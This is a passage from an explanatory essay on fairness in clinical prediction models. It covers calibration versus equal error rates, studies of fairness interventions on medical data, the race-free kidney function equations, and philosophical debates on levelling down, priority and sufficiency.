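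The method for equalising one of them is to withhold information. For a random share α of the better-served group, it replaces the patient's score with the group's base rate. Since chance picked these patients, the base rate is the right average for them, and the scores remain calibrated. The share is

α = (e₁ − e₂)/(e₀ − e₂),

where e₁ is the error rate in the worse-served group, e₂ is the rate in the better-served group, and e₀ is what the latter would be if everyone in that group received the base rate.

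By this measure, the false negative rate is 18 per cent in group C and 42 per cent in group D. Giving everyone in group C the base rate as their score would raise that group's false negative rate to 50 per cent. So α is (42 − 18)/(50 − 18), or 75 per cent. Three quarters of group C would get a score of 50 per cent, whatever their test results, to make the group's false negative rate as high as group D's.

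Pleiss and colleagues proved that, if the original scores cannot be improved, no other calibrated solution has lower error. They were unhappy with this result because the solution makes one group strictly worse off and leaves to chance which patients lose information. They suggested that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to attempt a compromise.

The method was tested on three datasets. Among 906 adults assessed for heart disease, it did little harm to the predictions, because the weighted error rate, which counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm, was already nearly the same for middle-aged and older people. In income predictions, equalising false negatives between men and women widened the gap in false positives. The method could not be applied to the COMPAS data, because even if every white defendant had received the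 base rate as their risk score, their false positive rate would have been lower than that of Black defendants.

### Clinical experiments from 2020 to 2024

These proofs apply to scores that cannot be improved. Real models make avoidable errors, and removing some of them might make up for the performance lost by enforcing equality. Several teams have tested this on medical data.

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, used three collections of American records: 198,644 patients from Stanford's hospitals, 8.1 million from an insurance database and 26,170 from intensive care. Their models predicted outcomes such as death, a long hospital stay or readmission within 30 days. They grouped patients by race and ethnicity, sex or age, which gave 25 combinations of dataset, outcome and grouping, and applied six kinds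 of penalty to each combination at ten strengths.

With few exceptions, penalising violations of equalised odds or equal opportunity more strongly worsened performance in every group. Calibration within groups generally worsened too. Occasionally a penalty widened the gap it was meant to narrow, as when the strongest penalty for unequal opportunity between men and women, in a model predicting readmission, left the scores of readmitted men and women further apart than before. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah caution that penalties may exaggerate the trade-off, and that methods which treat equality as a strict limit during training might reduce performance less.

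*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) found much the same with images. The researchers trained neural networks on two public collections to recognise a collapsed lung, a fracture or the absence of any disease ("no finding"). For "no finding", they gradually increased three penalties until the models met equalised odds across ethnic groups. The gaps in sensitivity and specificity disappeared, but AUROC dropped sharply and calibration became much worse. No group benefited at any penalty strength, because every rise in sensitivity came with a fall in specificity.

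When a model loses calibration, its adjusted scores no longer match real risks. If a guideline recommends treatment above a 10 per cent risk, doctors who follow it using these scores will in effect treat different groups at different real risks, rather than at the 10 per cent the guideline set.

The labels in this experiment were poor, which makes its results harder to interpret. A radiologist read 1,200 reports that software had labelled "no finding" and agreed with only 64 per cent of the labels. Agreement was lowest for patients over 80.

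In a larger comparison, *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained more than 7,000 models with eleven methods on ten sets of medical images, including X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. They measured the gap in AUROC between groups and the AUROC of the worst-served group. None of the fairness methods was significantly better than ordinary training, whether the test images came from the same source as the training images or from elsewhere. Half of the datasets had fewer than 600 images, so the comparison may have missed modest benefits, but it would probably have detected a large and reliable one.

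Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had better results, at least at first, in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using six training methods across four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients. With ordinary training, the false negative rate for an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some of the other methods closed this gap with almost no loss of AUROC.

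Two of the researchers, Haoran Zhang and Marzyeh Ghassemi, had also worked on the 2022 study in which performance worsened for every group. The results may differ partly because the two studies used different fairness criteria. The earlier study pushed the models towards equality in both error rates, while the later one judged fairness only by the more harmful error, which for most tasks was a missed disease. A model can equalise one error rate by shifting a group's scores up or down without ranking its patients any worse.

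Shifting scores in this way should damage calibration, and the results fit that. Among models for "no finding", those with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration, with correlations of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. These models also had lower average precision, which summarises how often a flag is right as the threshold changes. A developer who tracked only AUROC and the gap in error rates would have missed both problems and concluded that equality did almost no harm to performance.

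Equality at one hospital also often failed to carry over to others, and nobody could have known in advance when it would. Yang and colleagues tested their models on images from five other collections. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more the relationship was positive but weak. But when the task was detecting fluid around the lungs and patients were grouped by age, fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98).

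A gap between men and women can appear when a model is used on data from a new place. One model was about equally likely to call ill men and ill women healthy in the Californian dataset on which it was trained. In Boston, the rate of this error rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women.

### Post-processing in 2026

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested Fairlearn's version of Hardt and colleagues' threshold method in eight evaluations, in areas including criminal justice, lending, education and health. The main results concern demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same share of each group. When the shares originally differed by more than 20 percentage points, the method narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases. When they differed by less than 5 points, it widened the gap in 3 of 4 cases.

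The failures in the first category were mostly measurement problems. The criminal justice test data included only one Native American and seven Asian defendants, and groups this small determined the size of the gap. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, 13 of the 14 cases improved. The finding about small gaps is weaker than it looks because all four cases come from two lending datasets, but it is plausible that a method fitted to a tiny difference will mostly fit noise.

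The health data came from a survey of 15,830 Americans, and the models predicted how much medical care people used. For two of the three models, the method reduced the gap between racial groups in the share of people flagged, from 7 and 9 percentage points to about 1. For the third, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), the gap grew from 9 points to 25. The random forest had almost memorised its training records, so thresholds chosen on those records were wrong for new people. With thresholds chosen on separate records, the gap shrank to 4 points.

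The version for equalised odds achieved less on the same data. At best, it reduced the gap in error rates from 5.6 to 3.9 points, and for the random forest the gap grew from 5.3 to 7.1 points.

Accuracy in the health evaluation fell by between 7 and 13 points under demographic parity. Part of that drop occurred because the new thresholds also gave more weight to the less common outcome, and Narla did not separate the two effects. The same complication affects a result from consumer lending. One model had flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely to default almost three times as often as the richest quarter. After the adjustment, it flagged all income groups about equally often, but it did so by predicting default for about 40 per cent of borrowers at every income level, up from less than 4 per cent, when only about 20 per cent actually defaulted.

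### When a constraint costs little or helps

Forcing equality on the best possible model can only make it less accurate, so when a constraint improves a group's predictions, the original model must have been flawed. Such flaws are common. Yang and colleagues found that their X-ray models had learned to infer patients' age, sex and race from the images, and that the models which encoded more of this information had larger gaps in error rates between groups. A model that treats youth as evidence of health will miss disease in young patients, and training it to ignore age can correct that mistake. In the same study, models that encoded little about a patient's group also stayed fairer at new hospitals than models chosen for having the smallest gap where they were developed.

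A penalty can also help a group with little data. In the Stanford records, the model that predicted readmission had an AUROC of 0.66 for Black patients, the lowest of any racial group, and a penalty for departing from demographic parity raised it to 0.69. The penalty may have discouraged the model from relying on patterns that held only for other patients. But Black patients made up only 4 per cent of the records, and only about 45 Black patients in the test data were readmitted, so the improvement could be due to chance.

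Forcing equality on a model can also affect calibration in unexpected ways. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) describes a case outside medicine in which enforcing equalised odds widened the calibration gap between women and men but made the scores for women more accurate. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have concluded that the intervention did nothing but harm.

Equality also does little harm when a model ranks patients equally well in both groups and its performance differs only because of the thresholds. The groups' ROC curves then nearly coincide, and separate thresholds can bring both groups to the same point without flagging anyone at random. This is why separate thresholds worked so well for younger and older patients in the emergency department model of Şakiroğlu and Çolak. Some patients still lose out, because an older patient with a 40 per cent chance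 of admission goes unflagged while a younger one with a 30 per cent chance is flagged.

Finally, how much a loss of accuracy matters depends on the records used to measure it. Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that predicted patients' costs. Any change that moved more of the sicker Black patients into the extra-care programme would have looked like a loss when judged by costs, even though the programme would have reached people who needed it more.

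## How far can a gap be closed by improving the model for the worse-served group?

Levelling up means narrowing a gap by improving the model for the worse-served group without making it worse for anyone else. Petersen and colleagues argue that this could make performance nearly equal across groups in most medical applications, provided developers may change the data, the measurements or the clinical task as well as the algorithm. They admit that the path may be "long and winding".

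Their claim does not contradict the impossibility theorems. They judge performance by squared error, accuracy or AUROC, and exclude sensitivity and the false positive rate because changing the threshold improves one and worsens the other. Levelling up makes a model more accurate, which reduces the conflict between error rates and predictive values but cannot remove it.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

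A remedy works only on the kind of error that causes the gap. The table follows the scheme of Petersen and colleagues, with the main limit of each remedy added:

| Cause of the gap | Possible sign | Remedy | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few patients from the group (high variance) | Errors keep falling as the group's sample grows | More patients, or a simpler model | Each extra patient helps less than the last |
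| Measurements relate to the disease differently in the group (bias) | A separate model does better | A more flexible model, a separate model, or extra measurements that explain the difference | A separate model has fewer patients to learn from |
| Wrong labels | Records disagree with biopsies or expert review | Better labels, or a different outcome to predict | Experts and new tests are expensive |
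| A harder prediction (irreducible error) | Errors level off at a high value | New measurements, or a different clinical question | The measurement may be costly or may not exist |

The signs are only hints, and all of them except the one for wrong labels assume that the recorded outcomes are correct.

New measurements can help a great deal when the prediction itself is hard. In group D, giving a hormone test to only the 500 patients with an apparent risk of 30 per cent would identify the quarter of them whose risk is really 90 per cent. Sensitivity would rise from 70 to 92.5 per cent, and the false positive rate only from 30 to 32.5 per cent. Petersen and colleagues suggest using algorithms to help choose which patients should have such a test when it is too expensive for everyone.

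### New images and labels for skin cancer

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, managed to level up two models that detect skin cancer. They collected 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, each with a biopsy result. They matched 207 images of dark skin to 208 of light skin, mainly by diagnosis, age and sex, so those factors could not easily explain a gap. Then they retrained the two models on the collection. These are the AUROCs before and after:

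| Model | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Before retraining, DeepDerm ranked lesions on dark skin no better than chance. At its original threshold, it found 69 per cent of the cancers on light skin and 23 per cent of those on dark skin. Retraining on new images improved results for both groups and removed the gap, so the photographs of dark skin must have contained information that the models had not learned to use. Training methods designed to make DeepDerm fairer had not narrowed the gap when applied without the new images.

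Better labels may explain part of the improvement. Many training sets use labels from dermatologists who judged a photograph without a biopsy. When three dermatologists did this for the Stanford images, their majority vote identified 72 per cent of cancers on light skin and 59 per cent on dark skin. A model trained on such labels would learn to miss the same cancers. But better labels were probably not enough by themselves, because a biopsy had confirmed every cancer in HAM10000's original training data and that model still had a large gap.

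The retrained models performed equally across groups, but only modestly. Their AUROCs were 0.72 to 0.77, well below the 0.88 and 0.92 that the two models had reached on their original test data. Retraining and testing also used the same small collection, which contains only lesions that a doctor had found suspicious enough to biopsy.

More images of dark skin may not help much if they don't show the diseases the model will encounter in use. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained on skin cancers with photographs of mostly non-cancerous conditions, such as eczema and infections. Its balanced accuracy, the share of cases identified correctly in each category, averaged across categories, fell from 0.62 to 0.21. On the Stanford images, the gap between skin tones was 0.10 to 0.18 across four models, and no skin tone consistently did worst.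 This is weak evidence that skin tone matters little, because there were only 55 to 77 test images per skin tone. The effect of unfamiliar diseases is much clearer, so a clinic whose patients mostly have eczema should probably collect pictures of eczema first.

Improving a model for the worse-served group need not require much data. For two models already trained on a wide range of skin conditions, about ten labelled examples per category worked at least as well as the full training set. Even so, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pooled 18 studies, found that accuracy still tended to be higher on lighter skin.

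### Training for the worst-served group

A developer who cannot get new data can still change the aim of training. Instead of the lowest average error over all patients, minimax training looks for the model whose highest group error is as low as possible:

minimise, over all models, the largest of the groups' average errors.

Distributionally robust optimisation aims to improve the model for the worse-served group by giving extra weight during training to whichever group currently has the highest error. Unlike a penalty for inequality, it never rewards a developer for making the model worse for the better-served group, but it doesn't prevent this either. If group D's squared error cannot fall below 0.21, group C's could rise from 0.09 to 0.21 and the model would still count as optimal.

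*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared this method with ordinary training, using records from 212,140 Stanford patients and two intensive care databases. The study also tested training a separate model for each group, giving each group equal weight in training, and choosing among finished models by their results for the worst-served group. The models predicted death in hospital, a long stay or readmission. With few exceptions, no alternative did better than ordinary training for any group.

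The exceptions were small and mostly concerned calibration. In the model that predicted deaths at Stanford, equal weighting reduced the average calibration error for Black patients from 0.65 to 0.30 percentage points. Distributionally robust optimisation across age groups made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients.

It can be hard to tell which group is worst served, because average error depends heavily on the base rate. Stanford patients aged 75 to 90, for example, died in hospital about six times as often as those under 30. Training that focuses on the group with the highest error may therefore favour the group with the most deaths, even if the model already predicts about as well as possible for that group. Pfohl and colleagues tried to correct for this, without much success. They concluded that real improvement probably requires more patients from the worse-served group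 or measurements that make the prediction less noisy. Their datasets were large, though, and they note that such training might help more with small ones.

Separate models for subgroups can do better when they adapt what a model has learned from all patients. *Development and Validation of a Personalized Model With Transfer Learning* describes this approach for acute kidney injury. In 20 high-risk subgroups, it raised AUROC from 0.61 to 0.65 using the same 20 predictors. Many of the factors that predicted kidney injury well in the whole population had predicted it poorly in these subgroups. The gain is modest, and an AUROC of 0.65 is still low.

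### Correcting scores within small groups

Multicalibration extends calibration to many overlapping groups, such as women, Asian patients and Asian women. The algorithm divides each group into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share of patients in that band who have the outcome. If Asian men with scores between 20 and 30 per cent have an average score of 25 per cent, but 31 per cent of them have the outcome, the algorithm raises their scores. It then rechecks the other groups, because the change may have affected calibration for all men or all Asian patients, and continues until every error is within a chosen tolerance.

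Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, tested this on 160,016 emergency visits to a Boston hospital for adults and 22,222 to a children's hospital. Their models predicted whether the hospital would admit the patient. The researchers corrected the scores first by race, ethnicity and gender considered separately, and then by their combinations:

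| Average calibration error in the combined groups | No correction | Each characteristic separately | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 8.3 points | 7.4 points | 6.5 points |
| Children | 11.1 points | 8.6 points | 8.0 points |

AUROC hardly changed. A second method trained the model for both high overall accuracy and a low false negative rate in the group where that rate was highest. It reduced the average false negative rate across the combined groups from 14.2 to 12.5 per cent for adults and from 10.8 to 10.2 per cent for children. Because AUROC stayed about the same, the model probably raised more false alarms in exchange. At the children's hospital, flags also became less reliable at very strict thresholds.

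The groups still differed after the correction, with the adult model missing 20.6 per cent of admissions among Native American men and 14.4 per cent among Asian women. The first figure is very uncertain, because Native American men and women together made only 427 visits. The researchers corrected the model only for groups that contained at least 0.1 per cent of the patients, because in smaller groups the algorithm would mostly fit noise.

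Multicalibration can correct a score that is systematically too high or too low, but it adds no information about the patient. It would not change the scores for groups C and D, which are already calibrated. It also cannot correct label bias. In the adult data, doctors had admitted 39 per cent of white patients and 14 per cent of Black patients. Age or severity of illness may account for much of that difference, but the method would preserve any part of it that came from neglect.

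### Artificial patients

Another approach is to create artificial records for groups with too few real ones. In *Improving medical machine learning models with generative balancing for equity and excellence*, Theodorou, Danek and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on hospital records and used it to generate new patient records. They added these to the training data until every combination of group and outcome was as common as the most common one, then trained ordinary models to predict death in hospital.

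The researchers measured performance by the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and is high only if both are. Balancing only deaths and survivals raised the average F1 score from 0.38 to 0.46 in one database and from 0.30 to 0.33 in another. When they also balanced the groups, every group gained. The F1 score of the smaller age groups rose from 77 to 104 per cent of the largest group's, while for insurance groups the rise was only from 91 to 92 per cent.

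AUROC did not improve, however, so the models ranked patients no better than before. In both databases, fewer than one patient in six had died. Adding artificial deaths makes a model give higher scores and flag more patients. A developer might have achieved much of the same gain by lowering the threshold. The method has the advantage of requiring no change to the model or threshold, but the higher scores will generally overstate the risk of death unless someone recalibrates them. The artificial records are also based on patterns in the real ones, so they can't supply information the hospital never recorded about a group.

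### A floor for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with minimum-rate constraints. A hospital might require a sensitivity of at least 80 per cent in every group and allow some groups to exceed it. The developer tries many combinations of group-specific thresholds, rejects any that leave a group below the minimum, and chooses the most accurate of the rest.

They tested the idea on American census data, using a model that predicts high incomes and requiring it to select a minimum share of each sex. As they raised this minimum, the share of women selected rose until it matched the share of men, and then both rose together. Ordinary demographic parity, which reached equality partly by selecting fewer men, was the only method that made the model less accurate for men. Overall, though, levelling up usually reduces accuracy more for the same degree of equality, because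 it rules out lowering the better-served group's rate, which would reduce accuracy less.

In medicine, the drawback is mostly extra false alarms. In group D, raising sensitivity to 90 per cent by flagging more patients pushed the false positive rate to 77 per cent, whereas giving half the group the hormone test would achieve slightly higher sensitivity with a false positive rate of 32.5 per cent. If a hospital required both sensitivity and specificity to be at least 80 per cent, no threshold could meet both requirements in group D.

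Mittelstadt and colleagues accept the extra false alarms and want health services to pay for the follow-up. Whether this benefits the patients depends on the condition. Every patient the floor adds in group D has a 30 per cent risk. If a further test is worthwhile at that risk, the original threshold of 50 per cent was too high for everyone. If it isn't, these patients get a test that on average does them more harm than good.

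### Should the model know the patient's group?

Separate thresholds and separate models require the patient's group as an input, which usually makes predictions more accurate. But a category such as race may be a crude proxy for something nobody measured, and using it may build a false belief about biology into medical care. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race. The equation for kidney function is an example of what can happen when race is removed.

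Doctors assess kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute. It is hard to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from the level of creatinine in the blood. More creatinine suggests weaker kidneys. A 1999 equation raised the estimate by 21 per cent for Black patients, and its 2009 successor by 16 per cent. The original justification was that Black people had more muscle on average. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) rejects this as a misconception. However, people of African ancestry do have higher creatinine levels on average, according to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*.

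The adjustment mattered most near a threshold. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimate falls to 20 (in millilitres per minute, standardised for body size). With the 2009 equation, a white patient with an estimate of 18 would have qualified, but a Black patient of the same age, sex and creatinine level would have had an estimate of about 21 and would not have qualified until the disease got worse.

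In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended an equation that does not use race. Inker, Eneanya, Coresh and colleagues had developed it using data from 8,254 people and tested it on 4,050 others (*New creatinine- and cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR without race*, 2021). In the test data, the old equation overestimated Black participants' kidney function by a median of 3.7 units, and other participants' by less. The new equation tends to underestimate kidney function in Black people and slightly overestimate it in everyone else, according to *CYSTATIN C*, an article on monitoring kidney disease in people with diabetes.

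The change therefore affected patients of every race. The estimated number of Black Americans with chronic kidney disease went up, while the estimates for other Americans stayed about the same or went down. The projected national total fell from 29.6 million to 26.9 million.

*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* objects that the new estimates no longer mean the same thing for everyone. Under the old equation, an estimate of 75 corresponded to nearly the same measured function in Black patients and others, but under the new one it corresponds to quite different levels. This reasonable objection is essentially about calibration within groups. The harm from the errors depends on the decision. An estimate that is too low can lead to an earlier transplant referral, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce or withhold a drug the patient needs.

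Deleting the race adjustment and leaving the rest of the equation unchanged would have been less accurate, because that version underestimates Black patients' kidney function by more than the refitted equation does. The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine still supports the 2009 equation without separate values for Black people, partly because fewer Black people live in Europe.

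A better solution is to add a second blood test for cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter and whose level appears not to depend on race or ancestry. Inker and colleagues found that an equation with both creatinine and cystatin C, and without race, was more accurate than the new creatinine equation and had smaller differences between races. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, found that equations using both substances had the same average bias, 1.8 units, for Black and non-Black participants, although the figure for Black participants was very uncertain. Petersen and colleagues recommend this kind of remedy for a hard prediction. As is usual with such remedies, the test is relatively expensive and many places don't offer it, so the task force recommended the creatinine equation for general use.

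Removing the race adjustment did help many patients who were waiting for a transplant. American transplant centres had to stop using it in July 2022, and from January 2023 they had to credit Black patients with the waiting time they had lost because of it. Obayemi and colleagues examined the results at a large centre in Chicago, where 274 Black patients were candidates for extra time. Of these, 109 received it, gaining a mean of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7. By July 2024, 27 of the 109 had received a kidney. Another 104 candidates received no extra time because the centre could not find the old laboratory results needed to prove their claims.

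Even a perfect equation would not make access to transplants equal. In a national study of 98,561 people on the waiting list, *Identifying when racial and ethnic disparities arise* found that 76 per cent of white candidates and 58 per cent of Black candidates received a kidney within five years. Crediting candidates for the waiting time they lost may narrow that gap, but the old equation was probably only one of its causes.

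## Does fairness require equal performance at all?

Improving a model for the worse-served group often leaves part of the performance gap, and a hospital then has to decide how much the remaining gap matters morally. The case for equality starts from need, because two patients with the same cancer have the same claim to have it found, whatever their sex or race. Kuppler and colleagues, quoted by Mittelstadt and colleagues, defend equal error rates by saying there is "no obvious reason" why some people should deserve or need more prediction errors than others. Gaps also tend to affect patients whom medicine already serves badly. For example, pulse oximeters miss more low oxygen levels in people with dark skin.

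These are good reasons to find more cancers in the worse-served group. They are less clearly reasons to object when a model finds even more in another group. A missed cancer harms the patient just as much when the model misses equally many in every group.

### The levelling-down objection

In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1991) gave the standard argument against valuing equality for its own sake. He distinguished telic egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, from deontic egalitarians, who think it is unjust, which usually means that somebody did wrong in bringing it about.

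Suppose a model finds 90 per cent of cancers in one group and 75 per cent in another, and a software fault then lowers the first figure to 75 per cent. The model now misses more cancers, and no patient is better off. But the inequality is gone, so a telic egalitarian, who holds that inequality is bad in itself, has to say that the fault made things better in one respect. Parfit found this very hard to believe and called the argument the levelling-down objection.

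One reply is that equality is only one value among several. Someone who holds this view also cares about health, and can say that the fault made things worse overall. Parfit (2012) thought this reply was not enough, because a moral theory can reach the right final verdicts and still be wrong about what makes an outcome better. On his view, the loss of the better-served group's advantage is not good in any way, not even as a small good outweighed by a larger harm.

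Temkin (2000), in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, accepted the conclusion that Parfit found incredible, that levelling down makes things better in one respect. He rejected the objection's assumption that nothing can make a situation better in any respect unless it is better for someone. Many people believe, for example, that it is bad if the wicked fare better than the good, even when making the wicked worse off would benefit nobody. If justice can matter even when it benefits nobody, so can equality. Temkin did not conclude that anyone should level down, because equality is not all that matters.

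Deontic egalitarians avoid the objection more easily. If a gap exists because researchers neglected a group, they object to the neglect, and making the model worse for everyone else would not undo it. But their view gives them no grounds to object to a gap that nobody caused.

The dispute matters less to a hospital than one might expect, because Parfit, Temkin and the deontic egalitarian would all tell it to repair the fault. They could still disagree about whether to accept a smaller sacrifice. A pluralist who cares greatly about equality might accept one more missed cancer in the better-served group to close a large gap, even if the other group gained nothing.

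### Equality, priority and sufficiency

Parfit's alternative was the priority view, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Parfit (1997) illustrated it with a case from Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability, and can move either to a city where the disabled child would get treatment or to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, even if the healthy child would gain more. This reasoning doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the children, so it gives no reason to level down.

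A third view, sufficiency, holds that what matters is that everyone has enough. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, objected that the priority view can favour a small benefit to people already well off over a substantial one to people even better off. He thought special concern for the worse off should rest on compassion, which no longer applies once people have enough.

To compare the three views, suppose groups G and H each contain 100 patients with cancer, and a hospital can choose among three models with the same false positive rate in every group:

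| | Sensitivity, group G | Sensitivity, group H | Cancers missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal but mediocre | 70% | 70% | 60 |
| Unequal but better for both | 90% | 75% | 35 |
| Equal and fairly good | 78% | 78% | 44 |

Of the first two models, a strict egalitarian, who cares only about equality, prefers the equal but mediocre one, although it misses 20 more cancers in group G and 5 more in group H. On the priority view, the unequal model is better because the worse-served group gains too. On the sufficiency view, the answer depends on what level of performance is enough. If it is 75 per cent, only the unequal model passes. If it is 65 per cent, both pass, and the hospital needs another reason to choose between them. If it is 80 per cent, neither is good enough for group H.

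The third model is harder to judge because, compared with the unequal model, it finds three more cancers in group H but misses twelve more in group G. Someone who follows the maximin principle, always favouring the worst-served group, would choose it. Someone who gives group H extra weight but not absolute priority would choose it if they counted a missed cancer there more than four times as much as one in group G. If 75 per cent counts as enough, sufficiency gives no reason to prefer either model.

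A missed cancer in group H may not deserve more weight than one in group G. The priority view considers how badly off each person is, and a patient in group G whose cancer the model misses is as badly off as one in group H, however well the model serves the rest of group G. Extra weight therefore needs a further reason, such as that patients in group H are poorer, sicker or less likely to get a second chance at diagnosis. Those reasons often hold for disadvantaged groups, but a gap in sensitivity doesn't show that they do.

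Hoche and colleagues recommend choosing between equality and maximin according to the circumstances, and favour maximin when the worst-served group is large or at greater risk from the model's mistakes. They also suggest that correcting the model may do more harm than good if a hospital will see very few patients from that group. This makes sense if the aim is to reduce total harm, but it is hard to reconcile with maximin, because it gives patients a weaker claim when there are fewer people like them.

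A minimum standard for every group avoids that problem, since a small group is as entitled to it as a large one. This is the moral case for the performance floors that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose, but it is hard to decide where to set them. The accuracy of present care is a natural choice, because then the model would leave no group worse off. But if doctors already miss more disease in one group, a floor based on present care would allow that neglect to continue. A single floor for everyone avoids this, though perhaps no available model can reach it. Requiring only a minimum also seems to allow gaps above the floor that are too large. If a model found 81 per cent of cancers in one group and 99 per cent in another, few patients in the first group would agree that they had no complaint because the floor was 80 per cent.

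### When could levelling down be justified?

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be right when a law or policy demands strict equality, or when a group has an unfair advantage in competing for something scarce. For example, American colleges have long spent far more on some men's sports than on women's, and most could not afford to raise all spending to the higher level, so equality would require cutting the men's budgets. Sensitivity is usually different, because finding a man's cancer takes nothing away from a woman.

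Levelling down can also be a protest, as when Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. Gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all. Both decisions treated everyone alike, but closing the pools expressed contempt for Black residents. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that equal treatment can still do social harm, including stigma and a loss of solidarity.

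A developer could similarly make a model worse for the majority to give hospitals a commercial reason to wait for one that worked for everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues doubt that this often justifies levelling down in practice, because most developers who do it don't intend it or even notice. The tactic would also use patients with undiagnosed cancer as leverage. Refusing to release the model would put similar pressure on hospitals without giving anyone false reassurance.

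### People, coins and rooms

The levelling-down objection is about what makes an outcome good. A separate dispute is about whether unequal error rates show that a model treats anyone unfairly. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) considered eleven such criteria and argued that only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness.

In his example, everyone receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads. People are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm has to predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on each person's label as their score and predicts heads if the score is above 50 per cent.

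The first room has 12 people with coins labelled 75 per cent and 8 with coins labelled 12.5 per cent. The second has 10 people with coins labelled 60 per cent and 10 with coins labelled 40 per cent. If the coins land as often as their labels imply, each room has 10 heads among its 20 people. The base rates are equal, but almost nothing else is:

| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of those who get heads | 69% | 52% |
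| Average score of those who get tails | 31% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |

The algorithm ignores which room a person is in, uses the only relevant information, and makes the best predictions possible, so Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair. Yet it violates ten of the eleven criteria, so none of those ten can be necessary for fairness. It satisfies the eleventh, calibration, because a score of 60 per cent means a 60 per cent chance in either room. Hedden also argues for calibration on the grounds that if the same score meant different risks in different groups, anyone using the scores would have to read them differently depending on a person's group.

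One counterexample is enough for the argument, so the differences between real groups and rooms don't undermine it. Hedden also allows that unequal error rates may still be evidence of unfairness, that calibration may not be enough for fairness, and that people can use a fair prediction unfairly.

### Are patients like coins?

The example is convincing partly because a coin's label contains everything anyone could know about how it will land, whereas a clinical model's measurements rarely contain everything that could be known about a patient's outcome. In group D, a hormone test would have shown which patients were at high risk. If nobody developed that test because nobody studied patients like them, the gap results from an injustice. Hedden could agree but attribute the injustice to medical research instead of the algorithm. A patient might still reasonably hold a health service responsible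 for the result if it chose both the research and the algorithm.

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises another objection, which Hertweck developed with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. A coin's label is a fact about that person's own coin, whereas a clinical model predicts a patient's future from what happened to similar people. They argue that this difference matters morally, so criteria that fairness does not require for coins may still apply to predictions about people. The objection limits what the coin example can prove, but it does not by itself show that fairness requires equal error rates.

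A defender of equalised odds can also dispute what counts as an error. Before a coin is tossed, no fact settles whether it will land heads, but there is a fact about whether heads is more likely than tails. The algorithm gets that fact right for everyone. If errors are judged against that fact, the algorithm's error rates are zero in both rooms, so equalised odds holds.

The same reasoning applies differently to diagnosis and prognosis. A patient either has a tumour or doesn't, so a model that classifies an ill patient as healthy has made an error. If it misses a larger share of tumours in one group than in another, it violates equalised odds. When a model predicts the risk of a stroke in the next ten years, an error would be a low score for someone whose risk is high. A low score is still correct for a low-risk person who happens to have a stroke. An auditor could not measure errors in risk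 scores directly, because medical records show who had a stroke but not who was at high risk.

Hedden anticipated part of this. He argued that the example still works if the outcome is not a matter of chance, as long as people are assigned to the rooms at random. But random assignment matters because, before it happens, everyone has the same chance of ending up in the room where predictions are worse. Patients already have their sex and skin colour when they arrive at a hospital, so they do not face the same prospect of worse predictions.

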